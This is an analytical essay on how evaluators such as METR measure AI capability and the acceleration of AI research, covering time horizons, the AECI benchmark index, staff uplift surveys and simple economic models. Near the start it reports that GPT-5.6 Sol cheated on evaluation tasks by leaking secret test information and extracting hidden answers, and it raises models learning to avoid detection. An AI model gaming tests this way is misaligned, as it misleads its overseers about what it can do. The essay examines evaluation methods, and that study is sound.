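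METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

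| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Each way of handling the attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data on several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working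 years. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

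This reasoning was adequate for the question METR asked. If the best existing models were far from running AI research alone, a model of similar strength would be too, so a rough comparison was enough. The same reasoning would not work for measuring acceleration, because an evaluator who assumes that a new model lies near the long-term trend cannot use that model to find out whether progress has departed from the trend. The shared scores could have provided independent evidence, but readers of METR's report could not examine them.

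METR wrote a longer note on independence this time. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information but would not have approval over METR's conclusions about risk. METR reported that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. This may have included METR's judgement on automated research, because it rested partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

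METR also noted a limit of testing finished models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, they might have become safer or learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Too few long tasks

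Cheating made an existing problem worse, which is that METR has few tasks that the best models usually fail. It needs such tasks, as well as ones that the models usually complete, to locate the 50% point. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described this suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already completed almost everything in it. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

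METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper bound is about 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days). Estimating acceleration requires a reliable recent rate, which depends heavily on the newest models, and METR can measure their horizons least precisely. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

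The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because newer models' horizons rose and older models' fell, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Both trends were based on mostly the same models. METR considers the new suite an improvement, and the new doubling time lies within the old margin of error. But an evaluator that replaces some of its tasks could make a company's progress appear to speed up or slow down by this much.

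More long tasks would help, and METR was already building them in November 2025. But they are expensive, because timing a month-long task means paying several skilled people to work on it for a month. Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by February 2026, and METR noted in its review that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers.

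### Research that no program can score

Even a suite with many month-long tasks would cover only part of research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. When it ran an agent on a small set of real software jobs, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's 2025 progress report. Much of AI research is messier still, because researchers have to decide which hypotheses to pursue, what evidence would settle them and when to give up on an approach.

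In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these decisions by giving an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. Members of their team had written the papers with others and submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it has seen before. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the answers were not online. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

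The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

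The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither tried a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget left.

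Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software to check whether the scaffold had caused the earlier failures. The model found a better dataset than its predecessor had, but repeated most of the failures. It also used up its whole budget in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers published the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's full logs, so other experts can judge that case themselves. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest available model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Tests of models that customers can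 buy may therefore understate the abilities of the models a company's own researchers can use.

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that an agent's ability to work alone is a poor guide to how fast a company's research is moving, because companies have easier ways to speed it up than automating the whole process. METR's findings at Anthropic support much of this argument. The Indian Express reports that the company's acceleration came largely from researchers using models as assistants. The title goes too far, however, because a project still has to wait while people choose hypotheses and recognise dead ends.

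Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score step by step. If it is mostly step-by-step improvement, a company could double its pace with models that fail their test completely. An evaluator would then have to look for the speed-up in the company's successive models, including those it has not released. METR did this in November with the AECI.

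## Benchmark trends that include unreleased models

To find out whether a company's progress has sped up, an evaluator has to compare its newest models with those of two or three years ago, but benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it can place a model too strong for the old tests and a model too weak for the new ones on the same scale. METR used Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

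### How the index joins benchmarks

The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then predicts the AI model's score on the benchmark as

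score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models soon saturate it. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.15, a model with a capability of 140 would score 18%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 82%.

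A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These interdependent values can be estimated because the data overlap. For example, a model tested only on old benchmarks can be compared with one tested only on new benchmarks through models tested on both. The calculation also uses Bayesian statistics, which, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, naturally give a range of uncertainty for the results.

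The units are arbitrary. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. Other reference points would change every score but not the ratio between two growth rates, because the units cancel when one rate is divided by the other.

*Epoch AI*, a page of notes by hugobowne that draws on Anthropic's publications, reports that Anthropic copied Epoch's code and added its own benchmarks. The resulting index (AECI) covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The public and internal results overlap only sparsely, so AECI scores cannot be compared directly with scores on Epoch's index (ECI). For example, if a Claude model has an AECI of 153 and an ECI a few points lower, the difference has no meaning.

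The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to Epoch's scale and got a less impressive result. But he reportedly had a Claude model do the conversion, and his chart's score for at least one older model did not match the published score, as *Over eight months of progress in two* points out.

Adding internal benchmarks lets Anthropic keep measuring its models after the public tests become too easy for them. Because these benchmarks are internal, outsiders cannot rebuild the AECI from public results, as they can the ECI. METR could examine the AECI more closely than the public can, because Anthropic gave it sample tasks and rubric answers as well as scores.

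### From scores to an acceleration figure

To estimate acceleration from an index, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, chooses a break date, and fits one straight line to the scores before the break and another to the scores after it. If the first line rises by 15 points a year and the second by 30, the acceleration is 30/15, or 2.

The calculation is meaningful because scores on these indices rose in a nearly straight line for years. By one of Anthropic's own estimates, its earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, so one point corresponds to a little over three weeks of progress at that rate. The steady rise also let METR express its result in years of progress at the earlier rate.

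Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposed this kind of analysis as a way to detect a sudden acceleration, including one caused by the automation of AI research. In a post about the paper, Epoch AI cautions that it deals with the simple case of a single break, while a real acceleration might be more continuous. In that case, the second line shows the average rate since the break, not the current rate. Suppose that a company's pace climbed steadily from its old rate in October 2025 to 2.8 times that rate a year later. The average over the year would be 1.9 times the old rate, considerably below the company's pace at the end of the year.

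The analyst also has to decide which models to include. Epoch scores two smaller GPT-5 models at about 139 and 142, and GPT-5, released the same day, at 150 on its medium setting. If a company released several small models late in the period, counting them all would make its progress seem to slow. Counting only models that set a new record avoids this problem but leaves fewer points to fit the line to.

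### A check with published scores

Anthropic published its own estimates of acceleration in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports those estimates and gives scores read by eye from Anthropic's chart, so a reader can try the method.

Anthropic calculated the ratio with two break dates. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The rate before the break hardly changed because it was fitted to years of models. But the rate afterward more than doubled, because the later break left only two months of data, ending with Mythos Preview, which scored far above its predecessor.

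The scores give a similar picture. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 with an AECI of about 153, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April with about 161. That is 8 points in 61 days, or 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. (Anthropic's own figure of 67.4 points a year would mean a gain of about 11 points, so the readings from the chart may be slightly off.)

Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the old trend. A line that rises from 153 at 15.7 points a year reaches 156 by that date. The table shows how the ratio depends on which models the analyst includes after the break. The growth rates come from the approximate scores above, with a best-fit straight line when three models are included.

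| Models counted from February 2026 | Growth in points a year | Ratio to the old rate of 15.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 48 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 27 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 | 1.0 |

Including one more model nearly halves the estimate, and leaving out Mythos Preview removes the acceleration. More than one choice of models is reasonable. An analyst interested in the best model at each date would leave out Opus 4.7, because it was weaker than a model Anthropic already had. An analyst interested in the models customers could use would leave out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but not released to the public.

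Small differences in this ratio lead to very large differences in a forecast. The article applied a speed-up of about 3, roughly the middle of Anthropic's range, to METR's time horizons. If that pace held, by the end of 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The article called this unlikely and said Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

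This check shows how the method works, but readers could conclude little from the published scores in April 2026. It cannot confirm METR's figure of 1.9, which also covers models from the following six months. A reader can repeat the check with more recent data, using Epoch's dated scores for Claude models released before and after October 2025. That would test whether progress across Anthropic's released models has accelerated on tests that Anthropic does not run, but it would still leave out the unreleased models.

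### What the unreleased models add

METR included in its analysis several models that Anthropic had trained in the previous six months but not released. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them by codenames, and that Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to Infobae, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR said its own figure was higher because it had added data from new unreleased models.

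The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The unreleased models are more useful as evidence about the shape of the trend. According to Mowshowitz, their scores rule out the argument that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He was already sceptical of that argument but considered it valid based on public models alone.

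A single jump and a lasting speed-up look alike at first. Suppose a company's index rises by 15.5 points a year and jumps once by an extra 5 points just after the break date. After six months it has gained 12.75 points, where the old trend would have given 7.75, so the apparent acceleration is a factor of 1.65. This factor falls to 1.32 after a year and 1.16 after two, and it keeps moving toward 1 as later models arrive. If the company had doubled its pace instead, the factor would stay at 2.

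This allows a rough test of the single-jump explanation. Mythos Preview stood 5 to 9 points above the old trend, depending on whether the trend comes from the scores read from the chart or from Anthropic's fitted rate. At a baseline of 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 over a full year requires about 14 extra points. If METR's baseline was similar, the jump at Mythos Preview accounts for roughly two fifths to three fifths of the extra progress, and the rest has to come from other models.

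Including unreleased models also creates a problem with dates. An analyst usually dates a released model by its release, but can only date an unreleased one by an internal milestone, such as the end of training. Suppose the company releases each model two months after training it. If the analyst dates the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, progress that took fourteen months appears to have taken twelve, which inflates the new rate by about 17%. An apparent ratio of 1.9 between the new and old rates would then correspond to a true ratio of about 1.6. The analyst can avoid this error by using the same milestone for every model, which requires internal dates for the old models too.

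A similar bias arises if Anthropic's best internal models of 2026 are compared only with its released models of 2024, because companies had stronger models in development in 2024 as well. Anthropic did share with METR at least one old internal model, which METR calls Unreleased 2022. But METR's overall judgement covers a period that starts in March 2024, and the model is older than that, so it cannot be used to measure how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its released ones during that period.

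### How far METR's estimate varies

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its estimate of 1.9. An interval of this kind normally covers the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis, but not the chance that another defensible way would give a different answer. METR therefore repeated the calculation with alternative analysis choices and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

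The two ranges have nearly the same upper end, but the difference between their lower ends matters because a ratio of 1.5 would still be a large acceleration, while 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from none. Every choice METR tried gave an estimate above 1. Still, a reader who knows only the confidence interval would be more certain than the full results justify.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9, one of which is that Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress. Its earlier growth rate would then have been higher than the AECI shows, and 1.9 would be too high. The understatement would not have to be extreme. If the index showed 15.5 points a year before the break and 1.9 times as much afterwards, a true earlier rate of 21 points a year would lower the ratio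 to 1.4.

METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Competitors' scores would then be inflated relative to Anthropic's, and pooling them could hide part of a real speed-up at Anthropic. The pooled data presumably also lack other companies' newest internal models, and this omission would lower the ratio if those models were well ahead of the released ones.

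It matters which explanation is right, because a company working at 1.4 times its old pace would be well short of doubling it. An outsider could check for benchmark tuning by testing released models from Anthropic and its competitors on tasks that none of the developers had seen. If the Claude models did better on these than their index scores predicted, that would favour METR's second explanation. METR's overall judgement that Anthropic's pace has about doubled is similarly uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

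### Objections to the index

An index of benchmark scores covers only work that a benchmark can score. In NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report that METR concedes the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR describes the connection to broader abilities as uncertain. METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, which uncutnews reprints in German. They include evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

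Another objection is that no single number can describe a model's abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which makes it difficult to rank both on one scale. It also cites an Epoch analysis suggesting that models' scores reflect both general capability and a second dimension, which Epoch calls "Claudiness". The post therefore fits a statistical model with four separate skills.

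The mix of benchmarks in an index can affect how much acceleration it shows if a company's models improve faster at some skills than at others. For example, if a company moved its efforts from general knowledge to programming, its progress would seem to speed up on an index made mostly of programming tests and slow down on one made mostly of knowledge tests. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are Anthropic's own, and a company is likely to write tests for the skills it is working on.

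Anthropic may also train its models, deliberately or not, in ways that suit its internal benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises this possibility for Mythos Preview, whose AECI might be higher than Epoch's independent tests would justify. METR suggests nearly the opposite, that Anthropic tunes its models less than its competitors do, though both could be true if Anthropic neglects public benchmarks and concentrates on its own.

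Tuning produces a false acceleration, however, only if its effect grew faster after October 2025 than before. If tuning has always added 3 points to every Claude model's score, it raises the whole line without changing the slopes.

The baseline is questionable even if every score is accurate. METR acknowledges that there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If so, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. A longer baseline would help test this, but the further back it goes, the fewer models and benchmarks connect the old scores to the new ones. The result that includes all developers also helps, because it depends less on whether one company had a slow period.

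METR had only one year of data after the break, and a company trains few leading models in a year. Models trained a month or two apart probably share much of their training data and methods, so Models 2, 3 and 4 provide less independent evidence than three models from separate years would.

The capability estimates for the newest models are also the least precise because, as METR notes, these models are increasingly saturating Anthropic's benchmarks. On the made-up benchmark from earlier, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, a model that scores 50%, with a margin of error of two percentage points, has a capability between about 149.5 and 150.5. A model that scores 97% with the same margin could have a capability anywhere from 170 to 181, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the old rate of 15.5 points a year. Combining many benchmarks reduces the error, but only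 if enough of them are still hard for the newest models.

METR had evidence besides the AECI. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly, and these could have confirmed or contradicted the benchmark trend.

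## Staff surveys, interviews and usage records

METR also used staff surveys, interviews and usage records to judge how much AI was helping the people who build Claude. Unlike benchmark scores, this evidence can show whether researchers work differently because of AI. But most of it concerns uplift, and evaluators need further assumptions to estimate a rate of progress from uplift.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

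According to Brinsa, the twelvefold gain that staff reported for the most capable internal model came from informal polls in October on Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and the average was about 12. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, which was therefore about 6.

Infobae gives two of METR's reasons for treating the polls as very weak evidence: employees put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not an acceleration of the whole company. The format has other weaknesses. Slack normally shows emoji reactions to everyone in a channel, so late voters can see what their colleagues chose. A few very high answers can also pull up an average. If eight of ten voters chose 5 and two chose 40, the mean would be 12, more than double what most people reported.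 In figures from an earlier Anthropic system card, quoted in a forum thread started by wunan, the median uplift that heavy users reported was 2, while the mean was over 3.

METR could not compare the employees' impressions with its own experience of the model. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not provide them.

The interviews were more informative about how AI might speed up research. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI they now tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. These accounts are compatible, but Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic also wrote that AI was speeding up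 the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but "challenging to interpret".

### A trial in which developers misjudged their speed

METR had good reason to distrust self-reports, because it had run the best-known experiment on them. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, so a difference in completion times could be attributed to the tools.

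METR (2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80.

This mistake is understandable because a developer who uses AI knows how long the task took but has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Waiting for a model and correcting its output may also feel like less work than writing the code, even when it takes longer.

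The trial is now a poor guide to how much AI helps researchers. METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one specific setting, and the models have improved greatly since. But the size of the error in the developers' estimates is still relevant. They believed that tasks took 80 minutes when they took 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees were wrong by the same factor, their true uplift would be 8 rather than 12. Nobody knows whether people who use much stronger models in a different way would make a similar error, and theirs could well be larger. But an error as large as the trial's would explain only a small part of the gap between a reported uplift of 12 and an acceleration of about 2.

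### Later attempts to measure uplift

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The raw results suggested a speed-up of 18% among developers who returned from the first trial and 4% among new recruits, with wide margins of error. But Becker, Rush and colleagues judged these data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

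METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some participating developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. This can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the unaffected tasks, the trial will find no speed-up.

Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to define. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour may finish three tasks in that hour. If the developer records an hour for each task, the same hour is counted three times in the trial's data.

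Becker and colleagues at METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants had told them so. They considered their data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown, so the method that had earlier shown self-reports to be unreliable could no longer provide a good replacement for them.

METR (2026) then returned to surveys, with more careful questions than an emoji poll allows. It asked 349 technical workers separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to rise more than value. For example, a researcher who makes a chart in fifteen minutes instead of three hours works twelve times as fast, but if they would not have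 made the chart by hand, it was worth less than three hours of work. The same applies to the experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to skip, since they presumably skipped the less promising ones first.

The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. The answers could still be inaccurate, because a person can consistently overestimate AI's value throughout a questionnaire. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have helped them judge better, or it may have made them reluctant to give high answers.

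Evaluators can also estimate time savings from usage records, without asking staff. Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Deng compared this with the time the person had spent. The resulting time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13 (METR, 2026). Deng believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower and treated each factor as a soft upper bound.

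These figures can be read as upper bounds, partly because the transcripts cover only tasks people chose to give the agent, which are probably the ones it is good at. The factor also leaves out the rest of the working day. An Anthropic employee who thinks mainly of such tasks could sincerely vote for 12 while getting far less than 12 times as much done in a week.

### Counts of code

Records of code do not depend on anyone's memory. METR had such records from Anthropic, but the headline findings that Mowshowitz reproduces from its report mention the surveys and interviews and not these records. METR had already used a figure published by Anthropic to explore how much a single count of code could reveal.

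The figure is the eightfold rise in merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared software, per contributor per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Merged code is a better measure than all the code that agents write, since project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark, according to an earlier study summarised in METR's *Notes*. Still, as Anthropic cautions, accepted code can be wordy or unimportant.

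Kwa (2026), by the lead researcher on METR's time-horizon paper, concludes that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold rise in code output would mean coding agents alone had raised an individual researcher's uplift above 2 in all the standard economic models he considered. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

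A textbook model shows how such an inference can work. Suppose that research output depends on code and on all other work as follows:

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. In this model they keep the same split when coding becomes easier, so the amount of other work stays constant and output rises by a factor of 8^s. The uplift is 2 if coding takes a third of their time, about 2.8 if it takes half, and about 1.5 if it takes a fifth.

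The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would have risen only fourfold, and researchers would have to spend half their time coding to reach an uplift of 2. On the other hand, code and other work may be hard to substitute for each other. In the extreme case where every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, researchers could use eight times the code only if they also ran eight times as many experiments. Kwa's estimate is a lower bound, so it is compatible with the figure of about 6 that staff reported for Mythos 5 but doesn't confirm it.

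### From uplift to acceleration

Even a perfectly measured uplift of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. One reason is that AI may speed up only part of the work. If a share p goes 12 times as fast, the whole proceeds at

speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

times its former rate. This equals 2 when p is 6/11, or about 0.55. So if AI speeds up slightly more than half of the work twelvefold, the whole goes twice as fast. The remaining 45% soon becomes the limit. Even if the AI-assisted part took no time at all, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast.

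The other reason is that progress depends on computing power as well as on labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a person who writes experiments 12 times as fast does not thereby get 12 times as many chips to run them on. Economists often represent this with a formula in which L is labour, C is compute, and the exponent α determines how much labour matters:

rate of progress = L^α × C^(1−α)

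If compute keeps growing as it did before while effective labour rises twelvefold, progress speeds up by a factor of 12^α. That makes progress twice as fast if α is ln 2 / ln 12, or about 0.28, and about 3.5 times as fast if α is 0.5.

The table gives the acceleration that each model implies for several levels of uplift.

| Uplift | AI speeds up 55% of the work | Labour exponent 0.28 | Labour exponent 0.5 |
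|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 10 |

Self-reported uplift doubled from 6 to 12 between Mythos 5 and the newest model. That would raise the pace of research by only about a tenth if AI speeds up 55% of the work, or by about a fifth with a labour exponent of 0.28.

The calculation also shows why METR could conclude so little from the surveys. An uplift of 12 produces an acceleration of 1.3 if α is 0.11 and of 3 if α is 0.44, so without a much more precise estimate of α, the surveys are consistent with METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3. If the employees greatly overestimated their uplift and the true figure was 3, a doubling of progress would require labour to matter more (an α of about 0.63) or something other than AI-assisted labour to account for part of the speed-up.

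Redwood Research faced the same difficulty with an earlier figure of 4 for Mythos. Its post quotes Anthropic as saying it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its experience of the model. Redwood asked how far this made a fourfold uplift Anthropic's official view. As the table shows, an uplift of 4 could correspond to an acceleration of 1.5 to 2 under these assumptions.

The baselines also differ, because the employees compared their work with having no AI, whereas researchers already used AI during METR's baseline period, which began in March 2024. Suppose uplift averaged 1.3 in that period, the value METR's survey respondents gave for March 2025. A rise to 12 is then a 9.2-fold increase, and the exponent needed for a doubling rises only slightly, to 0.31. The correction matters more when the current uplift is small. If it were 2, effective labour would have risen by only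 about 54% since the baseline period.

The two models give the same result for an uplift of 12 but very different ones for an uplift of 100. If part of the work stays entirely human, the company can hardly exceed twice its old pace until AI takes over some of that part. If labour and compute can partly replace each other, as in the second model, further uplift keeps adding speed. Neither formula includes the feedback from better models raising uplift and so helping produce still better models. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models this feedback and examines whether it could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

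### Work that Claude leads

Future acceleration therefore depends more on which parts of research AI can do without people than on another doubling of speed at tasks it already helps with. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR received internal documents on autonomous work, but only this general conclusion is public.

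Anthropic has published a figure for this kind of work, its R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, so the figure is compatible with METR's finding, particularly if Claude mostly leads work outside the most important parts of training.

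Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model may overstate AI's contribution, or miss that of a person who shaped the work in an unrecorded conversation. A bias that stayed constant from February to August could not explain most of the increase, but a change to the rating model or its instructions during that period could explain some of it. An outside evaluator could test the ratings by asking the people involved to rate a random sample of the same work, although their answers would also be self-reports.

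The index does not convert directly into uplift or acceleration. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and gave no other help, people could spend all their time on the remaining 74%, and the team would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead. It could be smaller if supervising Claude takes much time, or if the 26% includes many tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

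Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and he considered near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes further fast growth conceivable. But a company will probably hand over the easiest work first, so the share could grow more slowly once mainly hard decisions remain, such as which research direction to pursue.

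### What readers cannot check

METR's public report does not show the wording of the Slack polls' question, which could change the answer considerably. The Indian Express describes the figure of 12 as a gain in productivity, while Infobae and Brinsa describe it as a gain in speed. In METR's survey, the median answer about speed was 3 and the answers about value were between 1.4 and 2. If the polls asked about speed and the same proportions held at Anthropic, a 12-fold speed-up would correspond to about a 6- to 8-fold gain in value.

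The response rate is also missing, and the employees who use the newest model most and are most enthusiastic about it are probably the most likely to vote. METR saw survey figures for each team, but readers have only the average from the polls. An average of 12 could mean that every team reported similar gains, or that figures were very high in product engineering and low among the people who train the models. The second pattern would contribute much less to the acceleration METR measured.

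Readers also cannot tell which employees METR interviewed. Someone who builds tools for AI agents and someone who waits for long training runs could give opposite but accurate accounts of the same company. Readers therefore cannot judge how many employees share the view of the interviewee who credited hiring.

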